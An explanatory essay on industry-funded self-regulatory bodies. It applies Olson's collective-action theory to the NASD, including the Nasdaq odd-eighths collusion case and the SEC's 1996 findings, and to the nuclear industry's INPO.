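# Industry self-regulatory bodies funded by their largest members: securities, nuclear power, chemicals and frontier AI

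## What these bodies are and why large firms might pay for them

A self-regulatory body is a private organisation that the firms in an industry create and pay for. It sets rules or standards for every firm and checks whether each one meets them. In the United States, such bodies have overseen securities dealers since the 1930s, nuclear power plants since 1979 and chemical manufacturers since the late 1980s. In 2026, plans emerged for another to oversee the handful of companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

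Dealers who traded securities outside the stock exchanges formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) under the Maloney Act of 1938, which let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, register and supervise such associations. In 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to become the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

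The utilities that run American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. INPO sends teams into its members' plants to judge how well the utilities run them.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, a few years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member must accept the programme's guiding principles and codes of management practice.

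### What counts as a self-regulatory body

Self-regulatory bodies have no internationally agreed definition, even in finance, where they are oldest. Skiles (2006), in *Self-Regulation in Financial Markets*, surveyed the financial bodies of several countries and found eight features common to all. The bodies pursue public aims such as protecting investors. They write rules, monitor compliance and can discipline violators. Industry representatives have a real part in running the bodies, which have procedures for managing conflicts between their commercial and regulatory work. A government regulator supervises each body, and each has legal authority from a statute or by delegation from the regulator.

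That list fits the NASD well but the other two poorly, because neither the nuclear utilities nor the chemical companies had any delegated legal power. The broader definition used here therefore does not require state involvement. When a body has a statutory basis, and a government agency approves its rules and can overrule it, the arrangement is supervised self-regulation.

A trade association, by contrast, exists to advance its members' interests, above all with government. One organisation can try to do both jobs, as the Investment Dealers Association of Canada did for decades. Skiles reports that it gave up its trade association role in 2006 partly because of a perception that it could not adequately protect the public while also representing the industry. Responsible Care is also part of a trade association.

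A standards committee writes rules but leaves others to check that firms follow them. The Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board in the United States is close to this model. It writes the rules for dealers in municipal bonds, and the SEC, FINRA and the banking regulators enforce them. Skiles counts the board as a self-regulatory body, but it doesn't meet the definition used here because it does not check compliance itself.

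A government regulator is a public agency that draws its power from law and can act against a firm whether or not the firm agreed to its rules. The SEC's *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation* (2004) explains why the US Congress left part of this work in the securities industry to private bodies. Congress thought direct federal regulation of the industry's inner workings would be too expensive. It also wanted rule-writers to be close to the industry's complicated trading practices, and it thought a private body could hold dealers to stricter ethical standards than the government's own. The release acknowledges that any organisation that both serves its members and regulates them has a conflict of interest.

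### Shared fate and free riding

Oversight costs firms money and is a nuisance. The usual explanation of why they pay for it anyway is shared fate, meaning that one firm's failure can leave every firm in the industry with less money, freedom or public trust. INPO's founding chairman said the utilities saw after Three Mile Island that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". Barnett and King quote him in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* to support a more general idea, that firms in one industry share a reputation much as fishermen share a fishery, and that any one of them can spoil it for the rest.

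Studies of share prices give the idea some support. Barnett and King cite one in which a drug recall by a single manufacturer took about 1 percent off the value of a portfolio of 50 rivals. The same study found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall. These studies show that losses spread but, as Barnett and King acknowledge, they do not isolate why. Outsiders may be unable to tell a careful firm from a careless one. The US government, for example, charged all chemical producers a fee towards cleaning up toxic waste dumps because it could not work out which companies had filled them. Outsiders may also be able to tell firms apart but find it easier to treat the whole industry alike.

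The better outsiders can tell firms apart, the less one firm's failure harms the others. A company widely known to have a good record therefore has less reason to pay for policing its rivals.

Shared fate gives firms a common interest in oversight, but no single firm a reason to pay for it. If inspections make a disaster less likely, every firm in the industry is safer, including those that contributed nothing and those that ignored the inspectors' advice. Benefiting from shared oversight without paying for it or complying with it is called free riding. Jennifer Nash, who has studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, observes that firms can enjoy many of an association's collective benefits without joining. She finds that the associations that have nonetheless imposed codes on their members are in industries that citizens and government see as lacking self-control, untrustworthy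 or inherently unsafe.

### Olson's argument

The economist Mancur Olson worked out the logic of this in 1965. His *Collective action* (Olson 2008), a short restatement for a dictionary of economics, uses the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imports. A farmer gets the higher price whether or not he has paid dues to the organisation lobbying for the tariff, and his dues alone will almost certainly not decide whether it passes. A rational, self-interested farmer therefore won't pay. Because the others have the same reason not to pay, a large group may do nothing about an interest its members share.

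Olson saw two ways out of this problem. One is for the group to be small, or for its members to have very unequal stakes. Let V be the total gain to the group from some common benefit, F the fraction of that gain that goes to one member, and C the cost of providing the benefit. That member gains by paying the whole cost itself whenever F × V is greater than C. This condition almost never holds in a group of a million equal members, where F is one millionth, but it may well hold in an industry where one firm has 40 percent of the stake. That firm then has reason to pay even if nobody else does, and the rest get the benefit free. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small".

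His other solution is the selective incentive, a reward or penalty that depends on whether a member has paid its share. Unions use one when they make membership a condition of employment, as do professional associations when they tie insurance, referrals or certification to membership.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, apply the point about large stakes to chemicals. They argue that a company like Du Pont bears so much of the harm and benefit from the industry's reputation that it gains by joining Responsible Care whatever smaller firms do. They also note that the many tests of Olson's theory have produced conflicting results, so his argument is better treated as a guide to where to look than as a law.

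The political economist Elinor Ostrom raised a different objection, based on case studies of fisheries, forests and groundwater. People who shared a resource did manage to govern it themselves, provided they could negotiate common rules, observe one another and enforce what they had agreed. Barnett and King draw on her work and on later research in which a sudden crisis often brings the parties together. That would help explain why some industries organise just after a disaster, even though the risk already existed. But because Ostrom's conditions include enforcement, her objection leaves open how rival companies could enforce rules on one another.

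### A worked example

Suppose an industry of five firms faces an expected loss of $50 million from accidents, and an inspection programme would prevent all of it. The firms differ in size and would bear the loss in the proportions below.

| Firm | Share of the industry's loss | Gain if firms bear all the harm ($m) | Proportional share of a $25m cost ($m) | Gain if firms bear a fifth of the harm ($m) |
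|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| B | 30% | 15 | 7.5 | 3 |
| C | 20% | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| D | 5% | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| E | 5% | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Total | 100% | 50 | 25 | 10 |

If the inspections cost $10 million and firm A gains $20 million from them, A will pay the full cost and still end up $10 million better off. D and E each save $2.5 million without spending anything. But B would gain $15 million, so it would also profit from paying alone, and A and B may each delay in the hope that the other will pay. They are unlikely to delay forever, because both have so much at stake.

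Firm A will still buy less oversight than the industry as a whole would want. If accidents threatened a further $20 million of losses and a more thorough programme could prevent them for another $10 million, the five firms together would gain from it. But A would save only $8 million, so it would decline to pay the extra $10 million itself. Olson's theory predicts this shortfall in general, because the largest member stops paying when further spending would cost it more than it gains, and no smaller member has a reason to pay for more.

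If the original programme costs $25 million, no firm will pay for it alone, because even A would save only $20 million. Together the five firms would save $50 million, so if each paid in proportion to its stake, each would get back double what it put in. But if any single firm drops out, the others still save more than they spend. Even without A, the remaining four save $30 million for their $25 million. Each firm can work this out and is tempted to be the one that leaves, but if both A and B leave, the other three would save only $15 million and the scheme collapses.

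At this cost, the industry needs an agreed way to divide the bill and a means of holding firms to it. Firms usually pay their share through an assessment, a compulsory fee or dues, often set by the member's size. The means of holding them to it is exclusion, the power to shut a firm out of something it needs, such as insurance, a licence or the market itself. Exclusion is a strong selective incentive in Olson's sense, but it is hard for competitors to arrange among themselves because antitrust law often restricts what they may do to one another.

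Both cases assume that the firms bear all of the harm, but often they do not. Suppose the accidents would still do $50 million of damage, but four fifths of it would fall on neighbours, customers or taxpayers who cannot recover it. The industry's own expected loss is then $10 million, and A's share of that is $4 million, so A would not pay for even the $10 million programme alone. All five firms together would have no financial reason to fund it either, because they would only break even. If the programme cost $25 million, they would lose $15 million by funding it, even though the inspections would save society twice what they cost.

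So firms pay to protect themselves against their own losses rather than the public's. The gap between the two depends on things outside the industry's control, such as who can sue, what regulators are likely to do after an accident and whether customers will leave. A law can widen the gap, as the Price-Anderson Act does by capping what American nuclear operators owe after an accident. The threat of regulation can narrow it, or even make a firm's losses larger than the damage to everyone else. An industry's willingness to pay for oversight is therefore poor evidence that the oversight is sufficient.

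### What can go wrong once firms pay

A self-regulatory body's good reputation is itself a reason to join, especially for worse performers, whose records it helps to hide. Their tendency to join for this reason is called adverse selection, and King and Lenox found signs of it in the chemical industry. In their account, firms left to themselves respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders can learn something from the differences. Once every firm has signed the same code, the differences are harder to see, and a firm with a poor record can cite its membership after an accident as proof that it took care. Members may also adopt the code on paper and skip the expensive parts. King and Lenox call the result a "smoke screen", which lasts only as long as outsiders cannot judge members' performance for themselves.

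The body has reason to admit every firm so that none can free ride, but it must also be willing to expel some of them to protect its reputation.

The other danger is capture by the large payers. A captured regulator serves the firms it oversees, or the largest of them. In 2004 the SEC worried that the private bodies it supervised were coming to depend on fewer and bigger members. At one of them, the National Stock Exchange, a single member accounted for about 47 percent of transaction charges in 2003, up from 29 percent the year before. The SEC called its evidence anecdotal and did not allege that this member got special treatment. It was concerned that such a body might go easy on a member whose fees it needed, or avoid writing rules that would disrupt that member's business.

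Olson's argument gives grounds for this worry. A firm with a large enough stake to pay for the body also has reason to care what it does, and paying gives the firm leverage. A common safeguard is to include public governors on the board, who have no material business ties to the regulated industry. They may reduce the large firms' influence over decisions, but the body still depends on those firms for money.

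### Four questions for each body

*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, the Tuck School of Business's summary of research by Andrew King and others, puts direct sanctions first among the conditions for an effective programme, followed by clear and impartial evaluation. Together with Olson's argument, this suggests four questions about the securities, nuclear and chemical bodies, and any body for frontier AI.

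1. Who pays what share? The answer shows whether the largest firms are carrying the others, and how badly the body would miss any one of them.
2. What can the body do to a member? Its powers may run from a private word with the chief executive to a fine or expulsion, and expulsion counts for little if a firm can do without membership.
3. Who sees its findings? A firm may report on itself, or face inspection by the body's own staff or by an outside auditor, which is third-party certification. The results may then go to the firm alone, to its rivals, to an insurer, to the government or to the public.
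4. What public power stands behind it? A government backstop is a public agency able to act against a firm when the private body fails or when the firm ignores it.

Whether the largest firms fund a body needs checking in each case. Olson's theory explains why they might, but a body can also charge a flat fee, charge per plant or cap what its biggest members owe. Dues may not be its main source of income. The bodies the SEC examined in 2004 also collected fees on trades, company listings and market data.

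## Securities dealers policing themselves under federal supervision, 1938 to 1996

The dealers who founded the NASD traded over the counter, meaning directly with customers and one another instead of on a stock exchange. Their business shrank sharply after the crash of 1929, and they complained of secret rebates and unscrupulous newcomers. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 allowed an industry's trade associations to draft a code of fair competition, which became binding once the president approved it. The Investment Bankers Association helped write one for the over-the-counter market. About 2,200 firms approved the plan and 44 objected, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The FINRA Donation*, a history based on papers that FINRA gave the society in 2024.

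The Supreme Court struck down the act in May 1935, and the code lost its legal force. The dealers kept their organisation going with the SEC's encouragement and negotiated with the agency over a replacement for the code. In January 1938 Senator Francis Maloney introduced a bill that the SEC had largely drafted. A committee drawn mostly from large firms then tried to soften it, for example by asking to change "violated" to "willfully violated". The dealers had some leverage because the SEC's staff admitted that they did not know the market's practices in detail. The bill became law as the Maloney Act that June.

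### Why the dealers accepted it

The dealers expected something worse if they refused to police themselves. McGowan (1974), in *The NASD*, a generally admiring history, describes the alternative as detailed regulation by a much larger SEC. The SEC had also considered making each firm choose between being a broker, which trades for customers, and a dealer, which trades on its own account. Most firms did both, and the SEC settled for requiring them to tell customers which role they were playing.

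The act also let members deal with one another at wholesale prices, while non-members had to pay retail. The SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience* calls this "government-sanctioned cartelization". It was a strong selective incentive in Olson's sense, because a firm that stayed out also lost discounts on mutual funds and could not take part in underwriting new issues.

Smaller firms feared that "large Eastern houses" would run the new association, and they seriously considered forming regional ones of their own. William O. Douglas, then chairman of the SEC, advised the organisers to build "from the bottom up rather than the top down", and the SEC insisted on a new election of officers. On 7 August 1939 the NASD became the first association to register under the act, and for many years it was the only one.

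### Rules, discipline and membership

To register under the Maloney Act, an association had to satisfy the SEC that its rules gave members fair representation, allocated dues equitably, guarded against fraud and provided for disciplining members. The Act required the association to keep membership open to any broker or dealer without a disqualifying record and barred it from fixing prices or minimum profits.

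Despite the ban on price-fixing, the NASD's members used their new disciplinary powers against price competition almost from the start. In 1939, 67 underwriters and nearly 400 dealers agreed to sell $30 million of an Indiana utility's bonds at no less than a fixed price. The bonds took 103 days to sell, compared with an average of 11 for similar issues, and many dealers cut their prices. The NASD punished them, but the SEC reviewed six of the cases and set the penalties aside because nothing in the act let the NASD discipline a member for breaking a price agreement.

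The SEC could also block rules. In 1942 it rejected a minimum capital requirement that the members had voted to impose on every firm. The extent of its power to rewrite the association's rules was disputed until 1975. Congress then required SEC approval for the rules and gave the agency clear power to amend them (Peirce, 2015, *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*).

NASD examiners visited firms without warning and checked their books, sales methods and charges. If they found a violation, a District Business Conduct Committee, made up of members from the same region, heard the case and could censure, fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm could appeal to the NASD's Board of Governors, then to the SEC, which could reduce a penalty but not increase it, and finally to the federal courts. McGowan reports that in 1973 the NASD expelled 61 of its 3,665 member firms and barred 183 individuals.

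Firms could still stay out if they gave up the discounts. In the early 1960s the SEC recommended making membership compulsory, but in 1964 Congress instead gave the agency power to regulate non-members directly. By 1983 SEC staff were supervising and inspecting about 600 of these firms, and the agency had concluded that this was a poor use of its resources. Congress ended the programme that year and made membership compulsory. From then on, a firm that the NASD expelled could no longer do any over-the-counter business.

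### Who paid and who decided

The NASD's Board of Governors set the dues each year and filed the schedule with the SEC, which could reject a schedule that divided the costs unfairly. Firms paid a membership fee, plus charges based on their registered staff, underwriting and gross sales. Larger firms therefore paid more, although the formula alone does not show how heavily the NASD relied on any of them. In 1973, assessments supplied about half of the NASD's income of just over $12 million.

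More than 300 people from the industry also served unpaid on the board and committees, and McGowan thought the association could not have afforded to operate without them. This arrangement gave a great deal of power to the firms whose employees filled the seats. A single district committee could decide which members to bring charges against, judge the cases and rule on applications to join.

By the late 1980s many of those seats belonged to market makers, the dealers who stand ready to buy and sell a stock at prices they display. The SEC's *Appendix* to its 1996 report on the NASD counted who served between 1987 and 1994. Market-making firms employed 39 of the 49 members of the Trading Committee, which proposed trading rules, and 36 of the 39 members of the Market Surveillance Committee, which decided whether to bring disciplinary cases over trading. Of 61 people who held office in two market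 makers' trade associations, 29 also served on significant NASD bodies, 24 of them at the same time.

The market makers included more than the industry's largest firms, since 512 firms were registered as market makers at the end of 1995. The SEC attributed their influence to their traditionally active role in governing the NASD. In 2004, the SEC worried about a different route to capture, dependence on large members' fees.

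### The missing odd eighths

In 1971 the NASD launched Nasdaq, an electronic system that displayed market makers' prices. By the 1990s Nasdaq had become the second-largest stock market in the United States, and the NASD both owned and regulated it.

A market maker quotes a bid, at which it will buy, and a higher ask, at which it will sell. The gap between the best bid and the best ask from any dealer is the inside spread. Most Nasdaq stocks above $10 traded in eighths of a dollar, so the spread could be as small as 12.5 cents. But if dealers quote only in even eighths (such as $20, $20¼ and $20½), the spread cannot fall below 25 cents. An investor who buys 1,000 shares and immediately sells them then loses at least $250 instead of $125.

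*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) compared 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks with 100 stocks of similar price and market value on the New York and American exchanges. Even eighths made up about 55 percent of quotes on the exchanges, close to what chance would produce. Nasdaq market makers almost never quoted odd eighths for 70 of the 100 stocks, including Apple. Trading activity and the other usual influences on spreads did not explain the gap.

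This looked like collusion because any dealer who wanted to buy could have broken the pattern by bidding an eighth more than everyone else. The average Nasdaq stock had eleven market makers and some had more than fifty, so somebody should have done this fairly often. Almost nobody did, which suggested that each dealer was holding back because it expected the others to do the same. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it requires no meeting or spoken agreement.

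Newspapers reported on 26 and 27 May 1994 the finding that NASDAQ dealers avoided odd-eighth quotes. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) found in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-8th Quotes* that on 27 May dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. The same happened in Apple stock on the next trading day.

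### The case against collusion

The dealers denied colluding. Cornerstone Research's *NASDAQ market makers antitrust litigation* recounts that researchers hired by the dealers' lawyers called collusion "extraordinarily unlikely" given how the market worked. The Financial Economists Roundtable also doubted that so many dealers could sustain a conspiracy. Entry was easy, since any registered market maker could start quoting a new stock at two days' notice.

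Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, offered an explanation that did not require collusion. Brokers could send an order to any dealer who had promised to match the best price on the screen, even if that dealer was not quoting it. Offering a better price therefore won a dealer little extra business and could put other dealers off. Godek argued that if competition leaves spreads at 25 cents or more for this reason, quotes will tend to cluster on even eighths, as they do to some extent on every exchange. He tested this on 2,486 Nasdaq stocks, using each stock's price, trading volume, volatility and market value to predict whether dealers avoided odd eighths. The model was correct in 87 percent of cases, compared with 66 percent for guessing that they always did. He also found no sudden change across the market after May 1994, which suggests that the dramatic falls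 in a few famous stocks were not typical.

Economists then argued over evidence from companies that had moved from Nasdaq to an exchange. *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes* (Barclay, 1997) found that spreads fell much further after the move for stocks that dealers had quoted in even eighths. *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?* (Benston, 2007) studied a larger set of moves and attributed the difference to 21 thinly traded stocks with very wide spreads. Barclay was a consultant to investors suing the dealers. The NASD had hired Benston in 1995 to review the original research, though he says it did not fund the later paper. The *Journal of Financial Economics* rejected Benston's paper.

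Even Benston accepted that some market makers had tried to fix prices, though he doubted that they had succeeded. The best evidence that they had tried came from the dealers' own telephone calls.

### What the SEC found in 1996

The SEC opened a formal inquiry in the autumn of 1994. Its staff reviewed thousands of hours of recorded calls and questioned traders under oath. Traders described a convention, taught to them by senior colleagues, that a dealer whose own bid and ask were 75 cents or more apart should quote only in even eighths. Before May 1994, quotes in more than 80 percent of the roughly 3,200 domestic stocks in Nasdaq's top tier fitted the convention. Dealers who broke it received harassing calls, and others refused to trade with some of them. One trader said he had given in to such calls when he was young because he "wanted to be accepted".

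The SEC also found that on Instinet, a private trading system closed to ordinary investors, the same dealers quoted the same stocks in odd and even eighths almost equally often. Prices on Instinet did not change what the dealers had to pay or charge the public, so they had no reason to police one another there.

Godek's account does not seem to explain this evidence completely. If offering a better price won no business, dealers would have had little reason to do it, but they would not have needed to bully anyone who did. His mechanism may instead explain the bullying. Because every dealer had promised to match the best price, one dealer who narrowed the spread cut the profits of all the rest. The Justice Department's separate investigation found no express agreement among all the dealers. The SEC agreed, but held that the convention harmed investors whether or not anyone had explicitly agreed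 to it.

The NASD had known about this for years. In June 1990 members of its Trading Committee discussed the convention, which one of them called an "ethic", and the calls that followed when a dealer broke it. They decided it was a matter for a traders' trade association. In June 1992 a senior executive described the peer pressure in a memo to management and recommended protecting dealers who offered better prices, but management did not investigate. In the SEC's view, the NASD treated wide spreads as a problem in its competition with the New York Stock Exchange for company listings, when it should have treated them as a possible violation of its rules.

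Meanwhile the NASD was pursuing a group of firms that the market makers disliked. Nasdaq had a system that automatically filled small orders at the best displayed price, and after the 1987 crash the NASD made every market maker take part. Some firms made a business of sending in orders on fresh news before market makers could update their prices. The market makers lost money on these trades and wanted the NASD to stop them. The NASD changed the system's rules four times to restrict such trading or reduce what market makers had to accept. The traders' association suggested one of these changes in a letter in 1988, and the NASD adopted it within a month. The NASD also listed a special telephone number for reporting violations of the system's rules. Its New York committee delayed applications from firms that seemed likely to trade this way and imposed restrictions that the NASD's rules did not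 allow.

The SEC objected that the NASD treated market makers more leniently than these small-order firms, though it took no position on whether individual cases against the firms were justified. Market makers had a duty to honour the prices they displayed. In 1994 small-order firms filed several thousand complaints that market makers had failed to do so, and an NASD committee excluded most of the complaints on grounds that contradicted the rule. Market makers were also slow to report their trades. During most of 1994, at least 3.6 percent of Nasdaq trades were reported late, compared with 0.09 percent on the New York Stock Exchange.

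The SEC counted the formal cases the NASD brought against firms that belonged to both the NASD and the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included the larger firms.

| Year | Failing to honour a quote | Trade reporting | Excessive spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 1992 | 2 | 6 | 17 |
| 1993 | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| 1994 | 2 | 3 | 65 |
| 1995 | 13 | 16 | 44 |

Cases over quotes and trade reports rose only in 1995, after the NASD learned that the SEC was concerned about them. The surge in spread cases is less impressive than it looks, because the rule behind them gave dealers another reason to discourage rivals from narrowing their spreads. It limited each dealer's spread to 125 percent of the average of the three narrowest in the stock, so a dealer who narrowed its spread could force others to narrow theirs. The SEC told the NASD to fix or repeal the rule.

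### The remedies

In August 1996 the SEC censured the NASD for failing to enforce its own rules and federal securities law. The NASD accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. Until 1975 the SEC had few ways to punish a failing self-regulatory body short of ending its registration, and it had rarely acted against one.

In November 1994 the NASD appointed a committee under former senator Warren Rudman to review its structure, but not the conduct that the SEC was investigating. The NASD followed most of the committee's advice and moved regulation into one subsidiary, NASD Regulation, and the market into another, the Nasdaq Stock Market. People from outside the industry took half the seats on each subsidiary's board and a majority on the parent's board, where member firms had previously been guaranteed control.

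Under the settlement, committees of members also lost their power to veto disciplinary charges the staff wanted to bring. Professional hearing officers would preside over cases, although industry members kept a majority on each panel. The NASD also promised its regulatory staff independence from members' commercial interests. It authorised $25 million for surveillance and enforcement and committed another $75 million over five years, on top of its 1995 spending on this work. It could ask the SEC to modify the commitment if the spending proved unfeasible.

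Other changes did not depend on the NASD becoming more vigilant. From January 1997 the SEC phased in rules that brought the better prices dealers had been offering on systems like Instinet into Nasdaq's public quotations (Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb, 2003). The dealers also paid $925 million to settle the investors' lawsuit, according to Benston.

### How the failure came to light

Outsiders exposed the practice. The New York Stock Exchange, a competitor, complained about Nasdaq's spreads in 1989, and *Forbes* reported the telephone calls in August 1993. The executive who had written the 1992 memo told colleagues he believed the *Forbes* account, but the NASD did nothing. When Christie and Schultz's study appeared, the NASD issued public denials and commissioned research to discredit it. One contract with an outside economist allowed the NASD to suppress the results by paying $1,000.

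The SEC had missed it too, although its own staff had warned in 1963 that friendliness among over-the-counter dealers could restrain competition even when they appeared to be rivals. It had approved the changes to the small-order rules that the market makers wanted, and a federal appeals court criticised one of those changes in 1993. In its 1996 report, the SEC conceded that it shared responsibility for preventing what happened. But once publicity forced it to act, it could subpoena the tapes, which no professor or reporter could do.

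Christie and Schultz could spot the pricing pattern because they had data on dealers' quotes. Bias in the NASD's discipline was much harder to see from outside. The small-order firms had alleged it, but they were interested parties. Even with its legal powers, the SEC often could not tell why the Market Surveillance Committee had declined to bring a case, because the committee had kept such poor records.

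## How the nuclear industry built its own inspectorate, 1979 to 1989

Unlike the NASD, INPO was not backed by an act of Congress, and no law required nuclear utilities to join or follow its advice. It worked mainly by telling each utility's chief executive what was wrong with the utility's plants and letting other chief executives see how those plants compared with their own. It also had the support of an insurer that the utilities jointly owned and a federal regulator that could close a plant.

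### From the accident to the institute

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open in one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island and let cooling water escape. The operators' standard readings suggested that the system was overfilling, according to the EPRI Journal (1980), the magazine of the utilities' research institute. Part of the reactor's core melted. Much the same failure had happened eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a shift supervisor worked out the cause in time to prevent damage. Devanney, a blogger hostile to most nuclear regulation, points out that nobody passed the lesson on to the rest of the industry.

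Utility executives began to organise within weeks. Selby, then chairman of the Michigan utility Consumers Power, described their efforts in a talk late in 1979, *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*. In April the utilities' trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, set up a committee of eight senior executives to direct the response. A second committee, under Byron Lee of Commonwealth Edison in Chicago, proposed a permanent institute to deal with how utilities ran their plants. William Lee of Duke Power and Jack Pfister of the Salt River Project, a public utility in Arizona, led the group that designed it.

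President Carter had meanwhile appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. It reported at the end of October. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the report by the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, quotes its demand that the industry "must also set and police its own standards of excellence". The Kemeny Commission wanted this as well as strict standards from the government's regulator. It gave public authority to an idea the utilities' executives had already had, and their plans were well advanced by then. INPO was founded that December.

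They also had reason to hurry. At a hearing the day after the report came out, Representative Morris Udall, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for nuclear power, said he had been moving towards a conditional moratorium on permits for new plants. The Senate had already voted for a limited ban on construction. Both details come from the U.S. Congress's *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident* (1980).

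INPO's leaders gave their own explanation in March 1980, at a public meeting with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. William Lee, by then INPO's chairman, said the utilities had assumed that a plant was safe if it complied with regulations, and had learned that this was wrong (NRC transcript, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1980).

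### Who paid

INPO's budget for 1980 was $11 million. By March, 54 of the 64 eligible utilities had paid and none had refused. The 64 included utilities that were still building their plants.

Lee described the formula to the commissioners. Each utility got one point for joining, one for each site and half a point for each reactor. INPO divided its budget by the total number of points, which came to about $39,000 a point. The table applies the formula to three hypothetical utilities.

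| Utility | Sites | Reactors | Points | Dues | Dues per reactor | Share of INPO's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | $97,500 | $97,500 | 0.9% |
| Medium | 2 | 4 | 5 | $195,000 | $48,750 | 1.8% |
| Large | 6 | 12 | 13 | $507,000 | $42,250 | 4.6% |

The large utility has twelve times as many reactors as the small one but pays only about five times as much. The formula also ignored how much power a reactor produced, except that plants of 100 megawatts or less got special terms. The largest operators paid the most in total, but Olson's "exploitation of the great by the small" does not describe this arrangement, because small utilities paid more per reactor and INPO could have survived the loss of any single member's dues.

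Large utilities may also have contributed more by lending staff. In March 1980, 11 of INPO's 36 staff were on loan from members. But INPO planned to reimburse the lenders for their employees' salaries, so a utility that lent an experienced operator would lose his work for a time but not have to pay for it. It could also expect him to return knowing how other plants worked.

Devanney asserts that the big utilities control INPO. The first board included executives from Duke, Commonwealth Edison and the Tennessee Valley Authority, all large operators, but also the general manager of Dairyland Power, a rural cooperative in Wisconsin. Investor-owned, public and cooperative utilities all had seats. The membership list alone doesn't show whether the large companies dominated INPO.

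The utilities may not have borne the full cost. Carter urged the state agencies that set electricity prices to let utilities promptly pass safety spending on to customers. By 2010 INPO's budget had grown to $99 million, and members paid according to the number of reactors they owned, which is closer to a proportional charge than the original formula.

### How an evaluation worked

INPO's first president was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral and the first captain of the *Nautilus*, the navy's first nuclear submarine. He modelled INPO's inspections on the navy inspections he had helped to set up. He told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that INPO would judge plants against "benchmarks of excellence", drawn from the best practice its teams found anywhere in the industry. A plant could comply with every federal rule and still fall well short of these benchmarks.

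Wilkinson expected to send six to eight people to each plant for one or two weeks. They would examine its management, procedures, training, maintenance, radiation protection and emergency preparedness, and watch the operators at work. He wanted mostly permanent staff on the teams, with one or two people on loan from other utilities. The first teams were still learning the job, so he called their visits pilots. In July, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (1980) reported that it had made three pilot visits and was writing criteria for eighty areas of plant operation.

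Notes from INPO's December 1985 inspection of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania show how its inspectors worked. The team started from a written objective that managers and supervisors should monitor and improve the station's work. They looked up the previous year's finding that managers were not involved enough in day-to-day supervision, and the recommendation that managers watch operations and maintenance often and follow up the problems they found. The team then recorded whether anything had changed. At the end of a visit, INPO presented its conclusions to the utility's top executives, and the utility had to write back with the actions it would take.

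INPO's evaluations became more elaborate, and by 2010 a team of about twenty evaluated each site every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, another third were on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were volunteers from other utilities who joined for a single visit. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site and up to two more writing up and reviewing its findings.

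### Ratings, training and shared lessons

In March 1980 Wilkinson had not decided whether plants would receive a grade. By 1986 INPO was rating them from 1, the best, to 5. According to the *Changing Business as Usual* chapter, about 40 percent of sites had a 1 in 2010, between 40 and 50 percent had a 2, and the rest had a 3 or 4. No plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

INPO also accredited the utilities' training programmes. Its staff analysed the tasks a job involved, then worked out what someone would have to study to do them. A utility could design its own courses within that framework. Before accrediting a programme, INPO reviewed its content, its management and the qualifications of the people running it.

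The remaining job was to stop another Davis-Besse. Utilities already had to send the NRC a report when certain things went wrong, but plants had no reliable way of learning from one another's reports. INPO shared the task of reading them with the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center, which the utilities had set up at their research institute after the accident. Lee explained how it would work:

1. Both organisations would read every report, and both would have to agree before setting one aside as having no lesson for other plants.
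2. If there was a lesson, they would decide which of them should pursue it.
3. Each utility would report back on what it had done, or why the problem did not affect its plants.
4. INPO's inspectors would check the answer at their next visit.

Without the last step, a utility could file a warning and forget it. INPO and the centre had already tried working together after an incident at Florida's Crystal River plant on 26 February 1980. Within about two weeks they had drafted a report that included recommendations for other plants.

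### The chief executives' meeting

INPO holds an annual conference for the industry's leaders. As of 2010, INPO's president would tell the chief executives every site's rating in a closed session. An executive whose plant was rated 4 had to explain himself during the session. At dinner that evening, INPO congratulated only the plants rated 1, in front of all the attendees. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, by a consultant who used to work in the industry, describes the closed session as a forced ranking from best to worst.

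Outsiders saw none of this, although Wilkinson had told the NRC in 1980 that inspection results would be part of the public record. Lee corrected him later in the meeting, saying each utility would decide for itself whether to publish, though every one he had spoken to intended to. By 2010 INPO gave its assessments only to utility executives and site managers, and it removed plants' names from the lessons it circulated. Secrecy may make employees more candid with inspectors, but it also prevents customers, neighbours and investors from adding to the pressure on a bad plant.

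*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, is the fullest account of how that pressure worked. Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews, and his access to people inside the industry let him describe INPO, which discloses little publicly. That secrecy also makes it hard for readers to check his informants' accounts against INPO's own reports.

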